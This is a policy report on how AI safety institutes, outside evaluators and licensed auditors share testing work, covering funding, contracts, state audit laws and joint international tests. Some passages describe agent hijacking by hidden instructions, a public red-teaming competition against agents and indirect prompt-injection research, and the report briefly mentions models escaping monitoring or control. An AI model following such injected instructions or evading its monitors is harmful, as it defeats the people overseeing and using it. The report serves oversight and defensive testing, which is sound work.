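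Evaluators own the results they get with Inspect and have no duty to report them to AISI. Different teams' results may not be comparable, because teams can use different solvers and numbers of attempts. A mistake in a popular scorer would affect everyone who uses it, so some evaluators have good reason to keep using other software.

Shared tests go out of date too. CAISI found this in its experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. A new system may resist the known attacks but still be hijacked by a new one, so testers have to keep adding attacks to the shared set.

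### Grants

AISI's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the average grant is about £450,000.

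Most of this money pays for research on making AI systems safe rather than for testing particular models. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

AISI also paired each shortlisted applicant for four weeks with a "research sponsor" who helped to improve the proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the proposal (AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*).

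AISI funds research on how society can cope with AI through its smaller grants, and recipients own their results. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) requires them to make every reasonable effort to share what they learn with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence. These are good terms for an independent group because AISI can't suppress an unwelcome result. The scheme offered up to £200,000 per project and had 20 recipients by April 2025. The UK government also announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, with the same limit per project.

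Funders still strongly influence which questions researchers study. Outside experts reviewed the applications for systemic safety grants, but AISI made the final choice. In the Alignment Project, each funder may score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are funders, so a developer could give a low score to a proposal that might embarrass it, though there is no evidence that one has done so.

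The funding terms are hard on small organisations. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports its progress. A nonprofit with a £240,000 grant for six months would need about £40,000 of its own money to cover the first month. AISI also recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months. At a webinar, one applicant asked how anyone could recruit researchers for a project that had to start within two weeks of the funding decision (AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025)).

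Grants can also stop without much warning. In February 2026 AISI announced that applications for the next round would open that summer. It later said on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar scheme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A group that had kept staff on in the hope of a second grant would have needed other funding.

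### Commissioned tests and bounties

An institute can pay an outside organisation to research a specific question. In July 2025 AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), hired the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK to study models' hacking and autonomous abilities. The contract is worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Of the 18 bidders, 13 were small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70% of each bid's score and price for 20%, which helps specialists compete with large consultancies.

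AISI also buys services that require little AI expertise. For example, it needed a supplier to recruit and pay participants for about 20 studies of how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, with an average of 200 participants each (DSIT (2025)). A research team could hardly recruit about 4,000 people by itself.

Bounties suit individuals better. In November 2024 AISI invited people to build tests of dangerous autonomous behaviour, such as a model copying itself across the internet. It gave applicants £2,000 for computing if it accepted their ideas. A successful task would earn between £3,000 and £15,000, at £100 to £200 per hour of development, which implies 15 to 150 hours of work. AISI also offered to buy or license solvers that improved agents' performance, provided they worked in Inspect. METR advised on the scheme.

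With a bounty, the independent evaluator carries most of the financial risk. AISI paid the full amount only if the finished test met its criteria, so a team could work for a month and receive only the money for computing. An organisation with salaries to pay will therefore usually prefer a contract.

With a contract, the drawback for an independent evaluator is that the customer usually controls the results. The public notice about the Rethink Priorities contract does not cover ownership or publication of the results. An evaluator that wants to publish findings that embarrass ministers needs the right to do so in writing before it starts work.

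Institutes can also pay outsiders to review their work. AISI commissioned a review of its risk assessment methods for about £64,000, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender. Publishing such reviews would let outsiders judge AISI's methods as well as its conclusions.

### Testing on data that nobody can share

Evaluators sometimes need data that the owner can't hand over, such as patients' records or a developer's logs of user activity. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for such cases. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) lists trade secrets, data protection and national security as reasons data, models or tests might have to stay confidential. CAISI expects to use the research to help organisations measure, for example, how much AI increases their workers' productivity.

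OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher analyse data without seeing it, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The data's owner keeps it on its own computers, and the researcher sends the owner a program to run. The owner checks that the program won't reveal anything private, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. A hospital could use this method to tell CAISI how often an AI system misread its scans without sending CAISI the scans.

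Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise to this kind of agreement, but it can't pay its partner. The two sides negotiate who owns any inventions. CAISI did not announce what it and OpenMined agreed about ownership.

The method's weakness is that evaluators often need to see what the software hides. For example, they can't catch a model cheating from its pass rate alone. They have to read the full record of what it did. The owner could let them inspect a small random sample of records, but would lose some privacy. Evaluators also need proof that the model on the owner's computers is the one the public will use.

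### The agreement with Scale AI

Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers. In early 2025 it announced an agreement with CAISI, then still called the US AI Safety Institute. The two would design tests together and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could have a model tested once and choose whether to share the results with institutes around the world. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that were unlikely to keep up with demand. The argument is reasonable, but Scale has a commercial interest in making it because it sells testing services.

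The partnership's first published benchmark was DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale released in October 2026, more than a year and a half later. The original plan listed maths, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Chemistry fits better with CAISI's later instructions to focus on weapons and other demonstrable risks.

DualChem is good evidence that the two can develop a test together, but much weaker evidence that developers will bring unreleased models to Scale and let governments see the results. Sharing is optional, so a developer can keep a bad result private.

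Scale's independence has also become harder to defend because Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Meta's competitors may not want Scale to test their unreleased models, and readers may question a good score for a Meta model. Scale could still develop tests, but someone else should run them on Meta's models and on competitors' unreleased models.

An unexpected benefit of the partnership was that Scale could release DualChem while CAISI was under orders not to publish. It is harder to suppress an institute's findings when an outside partner also has the right to publish them.

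### Consortia, competitions and secondments

Some work needs many organisations at once. NIST's AI consortium is large but has little public output, and a temporary group with one task can achieve more. In spring 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long competition in which members of the public tried to make AI agents misbehave. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about one in 29 succeeded, 62,000 in total (Gray Swan (2025)). No institute could have hired enough testers to make that many attempts. The prizes came to $171,800, less than $3 for each successful attack.

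However, the success rate is a poor measure of how safe the models were, because competitors stop when they win or get bored, and they copy tricks that work. The competition was much better at finding new attacks than at measuring how often attacks would succeed.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research that CAISI, AISI, Gray Swan and several developers later published on another public competition, which produced thousands of working attacks. According to the paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, gave the two institutes everything, and released part of the data to the public. This way, a developer can repair its product without learning how to attack a competitor's, and the institutes can look for attacks that work on many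 models.

Institutes can also borrow staff from evaluators through secondments. An expert on AI deception could spend six months at AISI, learn how the institute writes advice for ministers, and go back with a better idea of which results officials can use. But a small evaluator might lose a tenth of its researchers for those six months. The expert would also return knowing secrets about several developers, and might have to stay out of some of the evaluator's own projects.

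### The EU's experts and contractors

The EU has a more formal way to bring in outsiders. On 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise the AI Office (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Most members are academics, and they serve renewable two-year terms. At least 80% must come from the EU and its close partners, such as Norway and Switzerland (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Ten members are nationals of other countries, including China and the US.

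The panel advises on how to evaluate models and which ones count as a systemic risk. It can also issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects a model poses a concrete risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. No other institute in this report has a similar duty to respond to outsiders. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of the panel about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

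Panel members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. This rule is hard to apply to members whose organizations work with developers. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to place six people at OpenAI. The agreement is Apollo's, and he serves on the panel in a personal capacity. If the Commission excluded everyone in that position, it would lose many of the people who know most about testing. A sensible compromise would be for such members to stay out of discussions about the developer concerned.

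Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality. An evaluator on the panel might learn that a model had escaped its developer's monitoring, but be unable to mention it in their own organisation's report.

The Commission can hire contractors to do the testing. In May 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical help with assessing systemic risks (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)). It divided the work into six lots covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and AI's wider effects on society. An evaluator that knows only about biology can therefore bid for a single lot. The lots average €1.5 million each, which is a significant sum for a nonprofit but small compared with AISI's budget.

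### What gets in the way?

Secrecy is the most common obstacle to working together. An AISI researcher and a METR researcher could both be testing the same unreleased model without being allowed to tell each other. A developer could solve this by adding a sentence to each confidentiality agreement that lets the named testers talk to one another. It might refuse, since testers who talk are more likely to notice if the developer gave them different information.

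Security clearance is harder to get round, because an American nonprofit can't have its whole staff cleared by the British government. Inspect partly solves this by letting an outside group build the solver and test it on harmless chemistry questions before cleared officials add the secret questions and the marking scheme. The outsiders contribute most of the engineering without learning anything classified, but they can't investigate a strange result because they can't see the questions that produced it.

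Dangerous material is also hard to share, even when it isn't classified. A good set of questions about growing a virus could help an attacker, and a new method for removing safeguards certainly could. Evaluators can share the scores and keep the questions private, but other scientists then have to trust that the answers were marked correctly. The competition's solution of giving full data to a few institutes and a safe part to everyone else is probably the best available.

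Evaluators also want to hide their questions from developers, who could train the next model on them. AISI therefore wants "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer won't keep the questions. Sharing a secret test with more evaluators also increases the chance that it will leak.

Evaluators also work under short deadlines. AISI estimated in 2024 that a round of automated tests followed by closer manual testing takes two to four weeks. If a developer allows three weeks and four teams each begin with similar automated tests, they might all have little time left for harder questions. If one team ran those tests and shared the results after a few days, the other three could start on the harder questions immediately.

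AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model that closely resembles the one the developer plans to release. This would give everyone more time. But a developer can change a model's behaviour considerably in the last weeks of training, and AISI acknowledged that nobody had worked out how similar the proxy must be to the final model.

Many outside groups also worry that government funding could compromise their independence. METR refuses fees from developers, and public money creates some of the same pressure. When British ministers excluded bias from AISI's work in 2025, any group that relied on AISI's money to study bias would have had to change its subject or find another funder. Officials who pay only after the work is done have further leverage, even if they never use it.

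The worry that government funding makes evaluators less independent is reasonable but can be exaggerated. Governments pay for much of the world's university research, and academics still criticise governments often, partly because they have tenure, several funders and a right to publish. An evaluator can get some of the same protection by taking no more than, say, a third of its income from one government and by refusing contracts that require approval before publication. A more cautious evaluator could take no government money and accept only help in kind, such as free software or access to a model.

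### A workable arrangement

Institutes and evaluators already have most of the pieces of a better system. They lack an agreement that joins the pieces together.

| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared calendar | Separate access agreements with each developer | One confidential calendar per model, open to all its testers |
| Split of risk areas | AISI tries to avoid duplicating others' work, and the EU tender has lots for different risks | A lead tester and a second tester for each risk |
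| Common reporting | Inspect as shared software, and AEF-1's minimum conditions for independent evaluations | The same basic facts in every report |
| Replication | Occasional joint tests, such as AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 | A second team repeats any result that could change a launch |
| Urgent findings | Alerts from the EU panel, and direct reports to developers | A named contact at each institute, and permission to use it |

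The calendar should cover more than launches. In 2024 AISI suggested testing a model when it overtakes the best existing models during training, after a major update such as a new tool, and when outsiders discover a better way to get round safeguards. An institute is the natural choice to keep the calendar, because developers already trust AISI and CAISI with their plans. The institute should not be able to remove an evaluator it dislikes, so each evaluator should keep its own agreement with the developer.

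Institutes are suited to classified weapons tests and groups such as Apollo to deception tests, so those risks are fairly easy to assign. Hacking is harder to assign because both kinds of tester test for it well. They could take turns leading from one model to the next, which would also stop a developer from preparing for one team's habits. Having a second tester for each risk costs more, but it provides a backup if an institute can't publish or a nonprofit runs out of money.

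A shared reporting format needs only about a page of basic facts. Readers need to know which version of the model the team tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and computing budget the model had, how many attempts it made, and how many succeeded. They also need to know who paid for the test and what the team could not examine. Teams that report these facts can still disagree about what the results mean.

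Teams can't repeat every test, so they should start with results that might delay a launch or that contradict earlier tests. Suppose AISI sees a model finish a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and Irregular gets the same result with the same solver and computing limit. Each result alone gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 60% for the success rate. Combining them gives six successes in twenty, which only narrows the interval to about 15% to 52%. It would be more useful for Irregular to build its own version of the test, because copying AISI's set-up would also copy any mistakes in it. The two results could not then simply be pooled, but a similar result from a different test would be much more convincing than an exact repeat.

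Urgent findings need the clearest rules. The EU's two weeks may suit an enforcement decision, but they are far too long if an agent is attacking a real company. Software security has a better model. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards.

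An evaluator who finds a problem in an AI system should tell the developer and one institute on the same day. The institute can then warn other agencies, and allied governments if the finding affects them. Secrecy agreements that allow evaluators to tell only the developer would need an exception for this. Developers may fear that evaluators will overuse the exception, so it should apply only when people outside the company could suffer serious harm before the developer fixes the problem.

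## Can licensed private auditors do part of the state's work?

Private auditors could do part of the state's work, mainly checking whether developers follow their own safety rules. They are unsuited to tests that need secret knowledge, and evidence from another industry suggests that auditors go easy on companies that choose and pay them. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither has built a complete licensing system.

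### How the model works

In its full form, the model has five steps:

1. The state sets a standard. For example, a developer must test each new model for hacking ability before releasing it.
2. The state approves auditors who have the necessary skills and no serious conflict of interest.
3. The developer hires one of them and pays the fee.
4. The auditor examines the developer's records and systems, interviews staff, and reports whether the developer meets the standard.
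5. The state checks the auditor, for instance by repeating some of the work, and can withdraw its approval.

AISI chooses the question, runs the test and interprets the result itself. Taxpayers fund the work, so the developer can't look for a more lenient tester. If the concern were that a model could take over a hospital's network, AISI would have the model try to take over a simulated one. An auditor would more likely ask whether the developer had run such a test, who saw the result, and whether that person could have delayed the launch.

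No current law or plan includes all five steps.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who approves auditors | Must developers hire one? | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: SB 315 | Mostly the developer, within legal limits | Nobody | Yes, every year from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | State law and existing industry standards | A state agency | No | The developer |
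| White House Accord | The companies, jointly | Nobody | Only by voluntary promise | A committee of the company's board |
| UK assurance plan | Professional and standards bodies | Undecided | No | The customer |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an unlicensed auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governing (2026) reported that the law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from AI companies. The companies may welcome outside scrutiny, or they may expect the audits to cause them little trouble.

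The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The first audits are due in 2028.

Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework and related rules, such as publishing risk summaries before a launch.

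The developer writes the framework, so it sets much of the standard it is audited against. Suppose a company promises to test each model with 100 biology questions and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. An auditor can confirm that the company asked the questions and that the model scored 70%. The company would pass even if the questions were too easy or the threshold too high. The auditor could mention this in its recommendations, but the law does not require it to judge whether the model is safe.

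The developer chooses its auditor without approval from any public body, and can choose a different one the following year. The law does require the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. It also bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result.

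The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits may be tolerable for a 50-page security policy, but they would make it very hard to analyse the long records of AI agents.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. Another clause exempts any unredacted report officials hold from freedom-of-information requests,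 so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The law would be stronger if it guaranteed officials the unredacted report, because they can't check an auditor's work if they see only what the public sees.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. For even the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum fine of 3%. Companies may therefore worry more about the published report than the fine. A finding that a developer ignored its own framework could embarrass it with customers and give the attorney general grounds to sue.

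### California: a licence but no duty to hire

California's two laws, both enacted in September 2026, regulate the auditors and leave developers free to do without them.

AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join, from January 2029, before they can sell an audit of the controls that state law requires for an AI system. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register by paying a fee and supplying information about their business, qualifications and methods. They don't have to pass an exam, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

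Independence rules bar registered auditors from auditing a system they helped to build. Their employees may not negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit, or work on the audit if they held a relevant post there in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators removed that ban, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

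The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants, however, satisfy most of the independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The board knows how to discipline an auditor who hides a conflict of interest, but it has no obvious expertise in judging the quality of AI model tests.

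SB 813 adds a higher tier, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these organizations and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

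These organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law does not mention free computing. Shortly before the bill became law, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had supplied the computing credits for METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents.

The public will learn more about the auditors than about the models. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company, and neither law requires the company to publish it. The report must list the audit's limitations, including any evidence the auditor couldn't get. The higher-tier organisations also report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not their findings.

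A developer might volunteer for an audit to reassure customers or insurers, or to gain protection in court. Earlier versions of SB 813 offered substantial legal protection. The first version to address AI would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to disprove. Both provisions were removed before the bill passed. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

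Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because a certificate should not make it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit until anyone knows how well these audits predict harm. But developers now have a much weaker reason to hire an auditor.

A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that also had a dedicated standards commission and two levels of standard, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The final law gives the commission's job to an existing agency and doesn't require the second level. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill.

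Illinois developers need auditors from the start of 2028. California's criteria for the higher tier are not due until then, and its register may not open until 2029, so firms that no state has vetted may do the first compulsory audits. After that, Illinois could require developers to choose auditors from California's higher tier.

### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" for a further check. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure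 the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint an auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". That is fair, since the quoted terms let the company choose its auditor and include no duty to publish the findings and no penalty for breaking the promise.

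The words "or evaluator" also allow very different arrangements. METR's staff at Anthropic, who can publish without the company's approval, would presumably count, and a consultancy that reports only to the board might too. It is too early to judge which the signatories will prefer.

The accord could still lead to binding rules, as its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Illinois law already lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule or guidance document, if the state recognises one. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because its four commitments don't include reporting serious incidents.

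### Britain's plan to build a profession

The British government uses the term "AI assurance" for services that measure and check AI systems, including audits. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted about 524 companies selling such services in the UK, including 84 specialists. Most of this work concerns ordinary business systems, such as software that sorts job applications, so the figures greatly overstate how many firms could audit a frontier developer.

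In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which starts by trying to raise the quality of assurers. The department planned to bring together professional bodies and other groups to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need. These could later form the basis of a professional certificate or register. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

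In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits testing laboratories and certification firms by checking whether they are competent to assess others against a given standard. It could accredit AI auditors too, but only once there is a standard detailed enough to assess against.

For this reason, it makes sense to start with skills, and a code of ethics can be ready long before anyone agrees how to measure deception in a model. But a voluntary code has little influence on a firm whose customers don't care about it. The plan doesn't require developers to hire assurers, so it can improve the supply of assurance but doesn't create demand for it.

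### Speed and money against independence

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a response to a federal government that is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's dangers. Supporters of private auditors also have a practical argument. A firm can immediately offer a researcher a higher salary, while AISI needed special permission to recruit quickly and CAISI depends on Congress for its budget. If six developers each paid a hypothetical $5 million a year for an audit, the auditors would take in $30 million, three times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026.

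Spending on private auditing would not create more specialists, at least at first. Auditors would recruit from the same small pool as the institutes, and an engineer who turned down OpenAI to work at AISI might accept an offer from an auditor that matched OpenAI's pay and AISI's independence. Private auditing could then weaken the public institutes just when they had to start supervising the auditors.

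The first of critics' two main objections is that an auditor paid by the company it audits will be lenient. Both states ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract. This pressure is likely to be stronger in AI than in accounting, because an accounting firm has many clients, while an auditor of frontier developers might have only six possible clients and could lose a sixth of its income by upsetting one.

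The second objection is that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although none exist for much of frontier safety. California allows for such gaps by requiring industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor without a firm standard to cite will find it harder to resist a client who argues that the result is good enough.

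Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. Auditors can already check whether a company secured its model weights as promised, or whether a manager overruled a failed safety test, without a theory of AI deception. The lack of such a theory is a much stronger objection to certifying that a model is safe.

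### What happened in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a system very close to the five-step model. Its environmental regulator set pollution limits, and factories with high pollution potential had to hire an approved private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

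Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers to let their clients pass.

The researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' incentives at about half of the factories, picked by lottery. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a factory could no longer choose or reward a friendly auditor. Other testers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

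The experiment strongly supports the first objection. The state had approved these auditors and the standard was a simple number, yet the reports were badly wrong. Illinois and California would be unwise to assume that competence requirements and a ban on payment by result will do much better.

The Gujarat experiment also gives supporters of private auditing some encouragement, because the reports improved greatly without replacing private auditors with civil servants, once the auditors' income no longer depended on pleasing the factory. The experiment did not test whether private auditors can grow faster than a public body. It also showed that private money may not buy quality, since a factory that wanted a pass had no reason to pay for careful measurement.

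The second objection still holds, because AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. A tester in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. But two teams that run the same AI test a few times can get quite different success rates by chance. It is even harder to check whether a company's internal controls are adequate, since two honest experts may disagree. Repeating the work would catch an AI auditor who invented results, but would be much less likely to catch one who interpreted doubtful evidence generously.

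### How to make auditors stricter

The most useful remedy to copy from Gujarat is to stop audited companies from choosing their auditors and paying them directly. Illinois could do this with little new administration, because its law already requires large developers to pay their share of the cost of running the scheme. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditor.

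Random assignment would need some adjustment. If there were only about five capable auditors, two might have conflicts of interest and another might lack the right specialists. An auditor that moved to a new developer each year would also spend months learning how each company works, and would collect secrets from all of them. A fixed three-year term that the developer couldn't cut short would be more practical, and would let the auditor deliver a harsh report in the first year without losing the job.

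Random checks can deter cheating even if the state repeats only a small part of the work. If an institute repeats a random 20% of an auditor's tests and the auditor has falsified five results, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The chance of catching a single false result is only 20%, so the penalty must be severe enough to deter even one, as losing the licence would be. These figures assume that repeating a test always exposes a false result, which is optimistic for the reasons above.

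Other remedies are simpler. California could restore the 12-month ban on joining the audited company, and Illinois could give officials the unredacted report. Both states could require auditors to disclose how much of their income comes from each developer. A state could also let people sue an auditor whose negligence contributed to their injury. But the market has so few firms that the threat of a billion-dollar claim might drive them all out.

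### What a public institute must still do

Even with strict private auditors, an institute has to run the tests that need classified knowledge. It should also look for dangers that aren't yet in any standard. An auditor hired to check a company's framework has little reason to spend a month on a risk that the framework omits, while AISI can choose to.

The institute, or a regulator it advises, also has to keep the standard up to date. AISI's simulated networks went from very difficult to beatable within months, so a standard written in 2028 around a fixed set of hacking tests might be nearly useless by 2029. Companies and auditors can propose changes, but both gain from a standard that is cheap and easy to meet.

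Supervising auditors requires staff who could do the audits themselves. Someone who has never got past a model's safeguards can't easily tell whether an auditor tried hard enough. A government that closed its institute because private firms had taken over the auditing would lose the ability to tell good audits from bad ones, and would probably notice only after an accident.

Private auditors can still save the institute a lot of work. Much of what Illinois requires is routine, such as checking security procedures, incident reports and internal decisions, and it has to be done at every large developer each year. If auditors did this reliably, AISI or CAISI could keep its scarce specialists for the most dangerous models. The state should control how auditors are chosen and paid before it relies on their results.

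## How do institutes of different countries test together?

Institutes from ten members of an international network have run three joint exercises since 2024, mostly on models that anyone can download. They use the exercises to compare testing methods rather than to decide whether a model is safe. The British and American institutes have also tested unreleased models in parallel.

If institutes could rely on one another's results, they wouldn't each have to repeat every test. But a model's score also depends on how the test is run, including how testers draw out the model's abilities. A translated question may be harder than the original, and two graders may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. If Japan's institute scored a model at 75% and Britain's scored the same model at 85%, they would have to find out which differences in testing caused the gap before a minister could make much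 use of either score.

### The network and its members

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after governments agreed in Seoul to form such a network. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya was not part of the Seoul agreement. Germany and Italy were, but they are not separate members of the network.

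In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the UK and the US had already done with their institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the network's work, which had focused on testing methods since its first exercise.

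Members don't all take part equally. The US helped run the first exercise and contributed analysis to the second, but is not listed as a participant in the third.

### One model, three scores

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model made by Meta. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about joint testing, not about the model.

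One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, yet Singapore's team measured the model's score at 89.9% and the American team at 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

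Scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because anyone made a mistake. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the prompt, and got 82.7, which is closer to the model's best possible performance than the British score, which measures how it does with little help.

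The British and American teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but their scores differed by more than nine points. Such margins don't account for the choice of prompt, so a reader who saw only one team's result would have thought it far more certain than it was.

### The same questions in ten languages

For the second exercise, published in February 2025, the institutes translated 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then checked them.

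*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human graders found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but it doesn't identify which model was which. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. Most of these results come from a single run with few graders per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

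Translation could also make a question pointless. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would have failed the test without doing anything illegal.

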